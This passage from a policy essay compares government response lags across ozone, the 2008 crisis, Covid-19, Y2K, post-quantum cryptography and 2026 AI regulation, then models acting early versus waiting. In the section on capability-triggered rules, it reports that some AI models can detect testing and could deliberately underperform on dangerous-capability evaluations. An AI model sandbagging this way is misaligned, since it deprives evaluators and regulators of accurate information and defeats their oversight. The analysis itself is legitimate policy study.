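Most of these causes are not cognitive limits. Even an official with perfect judgement could not assess an AI model that its developer had kept secret, and would still have to wait for the comments. Anticipating effects does depend on judgement, but deep uncertainty would make this hard for anyone.

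### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them.

Progress then stalled. DuPont, the largest producer, had disputed the science, and around 1980 it cut back its search for substitutes because it saw no market for them. European governments with domestic CFC producers resisted limits. In March 1985 countries signed a convention in Vienna that provided for research but required no cuts in CFCs.

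Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but software had flagged the low readings as possible errors. In September 1987, before scientists had established what was causing the loss, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

Most of the 13-year delay came from a failure to agree. Agreement became easier in 1986, when DuPont decided to support limits because it could expect to sell the substitutes. The American government also had a strong reason to sign. Its environment agency estimated that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring long-run benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. Few global dangers offer one country so much benefit relative to the cost. Public understanding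 also helped, since shoppers had begun to give up aerosols before any law required it.

### The financial crisis of 2008

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that the way bankers were paid encouraged them to take risks that usually made money but occasionally caused enormous losses. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the argument's premise "slightly Luddite". Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund 18 days later and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation, in July 2010.

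Regulators were slow to act partly because they lacked authority. In 2000 Congress barred them from regulating most privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. But the Federal Reserve had been able to ban abusive mortgage lending since 1994, and it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008.

Bankers had reason to keep lending even if they saw the danger, because a bank that stopped early would have lost business to its rivals. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance".

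However, many insiders do not seem to have seen the danger. In 2014 the economists Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong examined the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities. The managers did no better than lawyers and stock analysts with no special knowledge of housing, and some groups bought more aggressively. If they had expected a crash, they would have sold their homes or put off buying. Bonuses cannot explain why people would risk their own money on housing, although people who profit from a boom may find it easier to believe in.

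Alan Greenspan, who led the Federal Reserve until 2006, admitted in October 2008 that he had been wrong to expect banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. He had not faced voters, so his mistake probably came more from misunderstanding than from political incentives.

### The first months of Covid-19

On 31 December 2019 the authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, later identified as Covid-19. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from the city that day. It had recorded seven deaths from the disease by the end of 2020. Britain introduced a national lockdown on 23 March 2020, 12 weeks after the Wuhan report.

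Each step of the response to COVID-19 failed somewhere. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness. Local officials had a motive to suppress bad news, which made the outbreak harder for others to notice. The American failures in February were of capacity and procedure. Health officials distributed faulty test kits, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month.

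Britain's delay owed more to underestimating how fast cases were growing. In mid-March the government's scientific advisers thought cases were doubling every five or six days, but a week later they revised their estimate to three to five days. Over 15 days, cases increase eightfold if they double every five days and 32-fold if they double every three. The advisers could do this arithmetic, unlike many participants in the laboratory experiments, but Britain was testing too few people to measure the growth well.

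The British public inquiry into Covid-19 reported in November 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. That figure comes from a model and depends on how people would have behaved without a stay-at-home order.

Taiwan's ministers did not have better brains than Britain's. They had experienced the SARS epidemic of 2003, which left them with a plan, an emergency command system and a public that took such warnings seriously. (They also governed an island, but so did the British.)

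### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored only the last two digits of each year because computer memory was expensive, so their programs might treat 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about the problem in print in 1971, but few managers paid attention until the 1990s. Peter de Jager described the danger in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993. President Clinton created a council to coordinate American repairs in February 1998.

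Fixing the Year 2000 computer bug cost about $100 billion in the United States alone, according to the Commerce Department, and very little went wrong. In one of the more serious failures, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people concluded that the problem had been exaggerated.

This is an example of the *preparedness paradox*, in which successful preparation makes a danger look as if it had never been serious. A short calculation shows why people should be slow to draw that conclusion. Suppose someone thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or a false alarm. If it is real, the chance of avoiding harm is 20 per cent without preparation and 90 per cent with it. A false alarm never causes harm. When no harm occurs, the chance that the danger was real is

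chance of no harm if real ÷ (chance of no harm if real + 1).

This is 0.2/1.2, or 17 per cent, without preparation and 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent, with it, so a quiet outcome after thorough preparation should barely change anyone's mind.

Better evidence comes from places that prepared less. Italy started late and spent little, yet it had few problems. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, and that repairing some systems after they failed would have been cheaper. But Italians used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed, and many of their services depended less on computers.

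The year 2000 problem was unusually easy to govern. Everybody knew the deadline, and a company that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit itself, whatever its competitors did.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI mainly according to its use, such as screening job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Commission had failed to anticipate the need for these rules, though few people outside the field had foreseen how widely such models would spread.

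In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, partly to protect European AI companies. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main obligations apply in stages.

| Rules | Original start | Revised start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
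| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delays in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Another was pressure from companies and governments that feared falling behind the United States and China. If AI time horizons keep doubling about every four months, they will grow sixteenfold during the 16-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses.

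### American orders on AI

The United States acted faster but less consistently. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office in January 2025. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) explains that Trump regarded the requirement as a threat to innovation and to America's lead over China. Trump had heard the warnings and removed the safeguard because of this rivalry, so more information about the danger might not have changed his decision.

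The Trump administration also tried to stop states from filling the gap with their own AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes the administration's plan to have the Commerce Department list "onerous" state laws by March 2026 as possible targets for legal challenges.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. The Blaze, a conservative news outlet, links this to the administration's change of course. The White House drafted an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models before release. Lawfare reports that officials cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly because of calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics said the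 order would slow American companies in their race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, in June, Trump signed a revised version that cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30.

Later that month, the fear about licences looked justified. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

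The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the other side of American politics, and adds that the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August without publishing it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order continued Trump's habit of relying on personal discretion and bypassing ordinary rule-making, and was not a change of principle.

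The administration was able to act within about two months of Mythos's release because export controls already gave it the authority. Ordinary legislation would probably have taken much longer, but it would also have produced public criteria that companies could use to prepare and courts could use to review decisions. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the case-by-case interventions as a source of major uncertainty for the industry.

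### Weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet relies on *public-key cryptography*, which lets strangers communicate securely because certain mathematical problems are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems that the main systems depend on. Nobody had such a computer, but the American standards agency, NIST, began seeking replacements in 2016 and published its first standards for *post-quantum cryptography* in August 2024.

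On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the NIST replacements for current cryptography. They also brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

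Officials had started to respond three days earlier, on 2 December. The NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, and two other government offices said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told these operators to remove several widely used methods but did not say that anyone had broken them.

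Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, and that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, stressed that the deadline was not optional. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

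The reassurance and the urgency are compatible. A rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains why. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old cryptography, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some information will be exposed if

x + y > z.

If a hospital must protect records for 20 years and needs four years to switch to post-quantum encryption, an attack developed at any time in the next 24 years would expose some of them. The attacker only needs to copy the encrypted records now and keep them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are already doing this.

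Many people did not understand the warnings this way, and secrecy made them harder to interpret. Anthropic had published unrelated research on 30 November about the mathematics behind some of the replacements, so it was unclear at first which cryptography was in danger. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected two of the most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

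The companies had good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them could have helped attackers. But the secrecy also left outsiders unable to judge how urgent the problem was.

The older delay in replacing cryptography had several causes. An American order of June 2026 set deadlines between 2030 and 2035, and much equipment is hard to update. Some people also made the excuse that quantum computers "may never turn up", which Whitehouse rejected. They may have misjudged an uncertain danger or wanted to avoid the expense. Work on one danger turned out to protect against another that the designers of that work had not expected.

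### Software flaws

The second link between AI and digital infrastructure involved ordinary software mistakes. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, used Mythos and other models to search for flaws in important software. Some large companies coped well. In an early update, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks had released more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

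The situation was different for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of some of its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review of this ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck.

| Status in the ledger on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
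| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. This is the stock-flow problem from the laboratory, with many possible flaws coming in and very few being fixed.

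The review probably makes the situation look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, according to Anthropic's own dashboard, and that the ledger left out flaws that companies repaired in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws. Still, 629 fixes is only about one for every eight reports.

People understood this problem, but there were too few to deal with it. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, which shifted much of the work to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

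Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the company made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. A deadline gives a negligent company a reason to hurry, but volunteer maintainers may not have time to meet it, and flaws could be published before anyone has had time to fix them.

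Users' spending on technology also matters. According to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap" leaves British organisations exposed to attackers who use AI.

### Comparing the lags

The table uses one early sign and one important response for each danger.

| Danger | Early sign | Response | Approximate lag | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Molina and Rowland's warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | Agreement between countries |
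| Financial crisis | Rajan's warning, August 2005 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 5 years | Misunderstanding and incentives |
| Covid-19 in Britain | Report from Wuhan, December 2019 | Lockdown, March 2020 | 12 weeks | Misunderstanding and lack of tests |
| Year 2000 problem | De Jager's article, September 1993 | American council, February 1998 | 4 years | Low priority |
| General-purpose AI in Europe | Open letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | Duties for developers, August 2025 | 2 years | Agreement and procedure |
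| AI hacking in the United States | Mythos, April 2026 | Executive order, June 2026 | 2 months | Industry opposition |
| Quantum attacks on cryptography | Shor's result, 1994 | NIST standards, August 2024 | 30 years | Low priority and technical difficulty |

The harm from a delay depends on how fast the danger grows, so a longer lag is not necessarily worse. The slow move to post-quantum cryptography may still finish in time, but a few weeks were too long for Covid-19. If cases double every three and a half days, waiting a week means four times as many cases. A week's delay in limiting CFCs would have made almost no difference. A government should therefore compare its usual lag with the doubling time of the danger.

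### How much of the delay is cognitive?

The strongest argument that cognition is a minor cause is that a limit everyone shares cannot explain why some governments acted quickly and others did not, or why one government's response changed from year to year. Human minds were much the same in Taiwan and Britain, and in the United States in January 2025 and June 2026. Incentives, authority and preparation did differ, and they often changed shortly before governments acted, as when DuPont began to support limits on CFCs.

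Somebody understood the danger early in almost every case. Rajan described the banks' incentives three years before Lehman collapsed, and de Jager gave managers more than six years' notice of the year 2000 computer problem. If accurate warnings are available but governments do not use them, getting the right people to listen seems more important than helping individuals think better.

Defenders of the cognitive explanation can reply that incentives depend on what people perceive. Politicians have little reason to prevent a danger if voters do not recognise it or will not notice that it has been prevented. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with American presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation before one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar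 of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Even a politician who understands disasters perfectly may therefore spend too little on preventing them. The preparedness paradox weakens the incentive further, because voters may see successful prevention as waste.

The reply is persuasive about disasters but less so about AI. Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI but give the issue little weight when they vote. Correcting people's beliefs about AI would probably change little unless it also made the issue matter more to how they vote.

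The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A company that profits from a dangerous product has a reason to spread doubt about the danger, and voters who are unsure will demand less regulation. People may even mislead themselves, as the financial managers who bought houses at the top of the market seem to have done. In such cases, requiring companies to disclose what they know could improve both understanding and incentives.

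### Hindsight and chosen cases

These cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample of dangers or of warnings. Historians remember Rajan's warning because a crisis followed, but other economists predicted crises that never came. Officials in 2005 had to choose whom to believe without knowing which predictions would come true.

Warning signs seem clearer to people who already know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely several outcomes had been. Those he had told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those he had not told. Even a careful inquiry may therefore judge officials too harshly.

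The measured lag also depends heavily on the starting date. For the year 2000 problem, the lag is about four years if counted from de Jager's article in 1993, but 27 years if counted from Bemer's in 1971. Someone who wants to show that governments are slow can usually find an earlier warning to count from.

Acting quickly can also be a mistake. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that had killed one soldier. The expected epidemic never came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing illness after the vaccine. Cases like this are left out of any study limited to late responses to real dangers.

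Researchers could reduce these problems by collecting warnings as they appear, before anyone knows which are correct, and recording what officials knew and what they would have to give up to act. For AI, they could start with the warnings from 2026, but some of the most important evidence is classified or held by companies.

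## Choosing policy before the evidence is in

Officials are deciding what to do about AI without knowing which of the current warnings will prove right. They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists and other experts, calls this an *evidence dilemma*.

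At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." The panel itself made no such recommendation, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The dilemma remains, since a government that acts on poor evidence may ban something useful or regulate the wrong thing.

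### Collingridge's dilemma

This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, one of the causes of the pacing problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote his explanation in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a town with a dozen cars could easily have changed its street plan, but few people would have seen a reason to. By the time smog and traffic jams made the reason obvious, thousands of families had bought houses they could reach only by car.

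The UN panel is mainly concerned with evidence that arrives late. In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology also becomes harder to change while people wait for it. Firms, workers and customers come to depend on the technology, and they may resist controls even if they understand the harm. Better forecasts would reduce the early ignorance, but they would not reduce this resistance.

### What grows during a delay

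The formula for time horizons also applies to delays. During a lag of L months, a quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of

2^(L/T).

According to the panel, AI's time horizon on certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months, in line with METR's figures. At that rate, it would grow 11-fold to 64-fold over two years.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
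|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 14 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

People with the growth bias that psychologists found in the laboratory would expect far less growth. By the formula for those experiments, someone with a β of 0.2 would guess that a 64-fold increase was only about 2.3-fold.

These figures depend on growth continuing at the same rate, and they measure the length of tasks, not danger. Readers could easily miss the second point. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported that AI's "task complexity" was doubling, but did not mention that the measurement covered only certain software tasks.

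Risk may grow more slowly partly because an ability does little harm until somebody uses it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI comes into use decades after its invention. Hospitals have good reason to be careful, since one tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

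Counts of recorded AI incidents have also grown more slowly than task length. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), they rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. They therefore doubled about every 14 months, the slowest rate in the table. A quantity that doubled every seven months would have grown about 380-fold over the same five years. Incident counts are also a poor measure of risk, because they rise when journalists pay more attention to AI and they include both minor and serious cases.

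Risk can also grow faster than the length of the tasks AI systems can handle. Suppose breaking into a bank takes a skilled person 20 hours. An AI system that can handle two-hour tasks is not much help to a thief, but one that can handle 40-hour tasks might do the whole job. The danger to the bank could stay almost flat through several doublings of task length and then jump.

### A model of acting now or later

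A simple model can show what the choice depends on. It uses five quantities:

- p is the probability that the danger is real
- H is the harm that a real danger would do if nobody acted
- c is the cost of acting
- e₀ is the share of the harm that early action averts
- e₁ is the smaller share that late action averts

Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, so a government that waits pays c only if it is. The expected costs, including harm, are

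acting now: c + pH(1 − e₀)

waiting: pc + pH(1 − e₁).

Acting now is therefore better when

c(1 − p) < pH(e₀ − e₁).

The left side is the expected waste if the alarm is false, and the right side is the extra harm a government can expect to prevent by acting early.

Suppose the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would do 1,000 units of harm. Early action averts 80 per cent of the harm and late action 50 per cent. If a government that waits pays for the policy only when the danger proves real, acting now is better as long as the policy costs less than about 33 units. For a policy that costs 20, the expected total of harm and policy cost is 40 if the government acts now and 52 if it waits. Acting now is therefore better, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that the 20 will have been spent on a danger that isn't real.

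Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma fit into this model. Early ignorance lowers e₀, because people who do not understand a danger write worse rules. Later resistance lowers e₁ and makes late action more expensive. If acting late costs three times as much as acting early, the break-even cost rises from 33 to about 43.

Genus and Stirling point out that scholars often cite the dilemma but pay less attention to Collingridge's remedies. He recommended keeping several technologies available, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and making decisions that people can correct. Correction matters in the model because the break-even cost doubles to about 67 if a government can repeal a rule halfway through, once the alarm proves false, and save half its cost. A rule with an expiry date can therefore be justified even if it would be too expensive as a permanent one.

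### How errors change the answer

Cognitive limits can lead officials to wait when they should act. The table shows how several changes affect the highest cost worth paying now.

| Situation | Break-even cost |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 33 |
| Officials think late action averts 70% of the harm, not 50% | 11 |
| Officials treat the harm of 1,000 as if it were 210 | 7 |
| Officials make both mistakes | 2 |
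| Early action really averts only 60% of the harm | 11 |
| One country pays the whole cost but would suffer a tenth of the harm | 3 |

Growth bias can lead officials to underestimate how much a danger will grow during a delay, and so to wrongly expect a late response to work almost as well as an early one.

Scope insensitivity can cause the mistake about harm. If officials correctly judged a familiar disaster with a harm of 100, but were as insensitive to scale as the policymakers in Toma and Bell's study, they would treat a disaster with a harm of 1,000 as if its harm were about 210. The two mistakes multiply, so officials who made both would reject almost any early action.

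When early rules fit badly, the break-even cost also falls to 11, but without any error in the calculation. Early action really is worth less, so a careful official should be less willing to pay for it. To an outside observer, this official would look the same as one with growth bias, because both would reject a policy costing 20.

The last row shows a problem of incentives. Even a government that judges everything correctly will refuse to pay more than about 3 if most of the benefit goes to other countries. Training officials to understand exponential growth would not change that, but an agreement to share the cost might.

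Errors can also make officials act too soon. Vivid stories may raise their estimate of p, and confidence in their own foresight may raise their estimate of e₀. Honest disagreement matters as well. With the other figures unchanged, the chances of extinction from AI that specialists and superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament (3 and 0.38 per cent) lead to break-even costs of about 9 and 1. (Extinction would of course do far more harm than the 1,000 units here, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the answer is to p.)

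The model often makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that governments will learn the truth without having to seek it. The panel notes that government experts mostly see only the test data that AI developers choose to share, so a government could wait two years and learn nothing. But people learn about some harms only by using a technology, so a ban could cut off the evidence needed to decide whether to lift it. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can supply a reliable p, so the model is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

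### Early precaution or a pause

The case for acting early is strongest when harm would be irreversible, because late action then prevents very little of it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says in a United Nations press release (2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is compatible with any probability of catastrophe above zero, so it does not show that one is likely. But if the harm would be large enough, even a small probability can justify considerable sacrifices to prevent it.

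Slowing a technology also reduces how much it grows before a government can respond. If the response takes two years, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight would reduce growth over that period from 64-fold to 8-fold.

Precaution can apply to only part of a technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recommends delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. One of his examples is a method of enriching uranium with lasers, which could make it easier to build nuclear weapons in secret. The benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for that risk. Even if every possible invention will eventually be made, it is better to develop a vaccine before the pathogen it protects against.

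This position assumes that people can recognise a dangerous line of research before it does harm, though they need not know exactly what the harm would be. They must also be able to tell when it is safe to resume the work, or a temporary pause may become permanent by default.

The main drawback of a pause is the loss or delay of benefits. The panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. A pause on only the most powerful general-purpose models need not stop narrow tools like this, so how much is lost depends heavily on how precisely governments can define the pause. A pause by one developer or country may also achieve little if less cautious rivals continue.

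### Rules that a measurement triggers

A government can also write a rule in advance that applies only once tests show that AI can do a specified thing, such as complete a certain kind of cyberattack. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends capability thresholds, independent audits and staged deployment for extreme uses of AI, and ordinary standards and liability law for most other uses.

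This approach is attractive because society pays the full cost only if there is some sign of danger, and it avoids much of the policy lag because the rule has already been debated. Suppose a policy costs 30 and the other figures from the model stay the same. A timely alarm lets the government avert 75 per cent of the harm, and the test gives a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where there is no danger. If the test misses a real danger, the government acts late.

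| Policy | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 50 |
| Wait | 53 |
| Trigger, with a test that detects 90% of real dangers | 33 |
| Trigger, with a test that detects 50% | 43 |
| Trigger, with a test that detects 10% | 53 |

The trigger is worth having if the test is good and if preparing the rule and running the tests cost less than about 17. If the test is bad, the trigger is no better than waiting, and may be worse if people relax because they think someone is keeping watch.

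The panel gives several reasons to worry about the tests. AI developers set their own risk thresholds, without a standard method or outside verification. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and could deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. A trigger may also come too late for a downloadable model, because its developer cannot recall it.

Despite this, the panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It describes tests that are harder to memorise, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would raise the detection rate and, judging by the table, could be worth a lot even if far from perfect.

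Supporters of triggers need to know which abilities to measure and what level is dangerous, but they do not need to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive, which forecasters have found difficult. A disaster would not activate a trigger if it came from an ability nobody had thought to test, or from several harmless-looking systems interacting. Makrehchi suggests evaluating the whole approach by checking whether audits and incident reports reduce harm or whether harm grows faster than oversight.

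### Resilience and institutional reform

Another way to cope with poor foresight is to reduce the damage from whatever happens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts this with the more common approach of controlling which abilities AI systems have and who can use them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. They also want institutions to change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make trials faster and more efficient, whereas some people ignore the delay and others treat it as a reason to expect little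 from AI.

In the model, resilience raises e₁, the share of harm that late action averts. If backups, spare staff and better emergency plans raised it from 50 to 70 per cent, expected harm would fall by 20 units and the break-even cost of acting now would fall from 33 to 11. Officials with growth bias wrongly assume that late action already averts 70 per cent of harm, and resilience could make it that effective. The same measures may help with several dangers. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week can cope with an AI-assisted attack, a faulty software update or a flood.

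Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Their position requires little foresight about particular disasters, but it depends on a prediction that organisations will adopt AI slowly enough to give society time to adapt. Criminals, however, do not need a safety committee's approval, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks is weak evidence of how quickly attackers will use the same systems. Institutional reform also faces the bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI, so a ministry that takes ten years to adopt a new computer system may take as long to reorganise itself.

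The main cost of resilience is steady spending on capacity that stands idle in good years, which voters may see as waste. Resilience also does little against a disaster from which nobody could recover.

### Waiting for evidence

In the model, waiting is the right choice when early action is expensive, the danger is probably not real, or a late response would work nearly as well. Some historical evidence supports waiting. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and reduced their emissions later. Supporters of controls often lost the early arguments, but their case became easier to win as the number of cars grew and engineers found cheaper ways to cut pollution.

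Fear can also be a poor guide to which technologies need the strictest control. The article compares the roughly 4,000 deaths that researchers expect from Chernobyl's radiation with the estimated 13,200 deaths caused by American coal power in 2010 alone. A country that rejected nuclear power out of fear and burned coal instead would probably have lost more lives. But the article also attributes nuclear power's good safety record to precautions that engineers built in, such as several layers of safeguards, so the comparison is only partly an argument for waiting.

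According to the article, regulators who acted late tended to do best when they already understood how a technology caused harm, even if the technology was new. A new engine's exhaust, for example, contains familiar chemicals. Regulators tended to do worse when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people reacted, or when the technology was a broad and loosely defined set of abilities. AI seems to fit all three descriptions.

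People who prefer to wait for evidence assume they will recognise it when it comes and act on it promptly. They also assume the harm will build up gradually enough to reverse. Late regulation of car exhaust still worked because the air cleared once emissions fell. Any harm that happens during the wait falls on people who may have had no say in the decision.

### Surveillance and enforcement

Bostrom considers a much more drastic policy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

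To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. The world is vulnerable because a few people would destroy civilisation if they could, states cannot reliably stop them, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that need cooperation. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true,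 but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives would not help much. Suppose we do not know whether a catastrophe would take one willing person or a million, and we treat each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people would then move us only about a third of one of the six steps, reducing the risk by about 5 per cent. If this is right, the moral improvement that Persson and Savulescu recommend would do little against this kind of danger unless it reached almost everybody.

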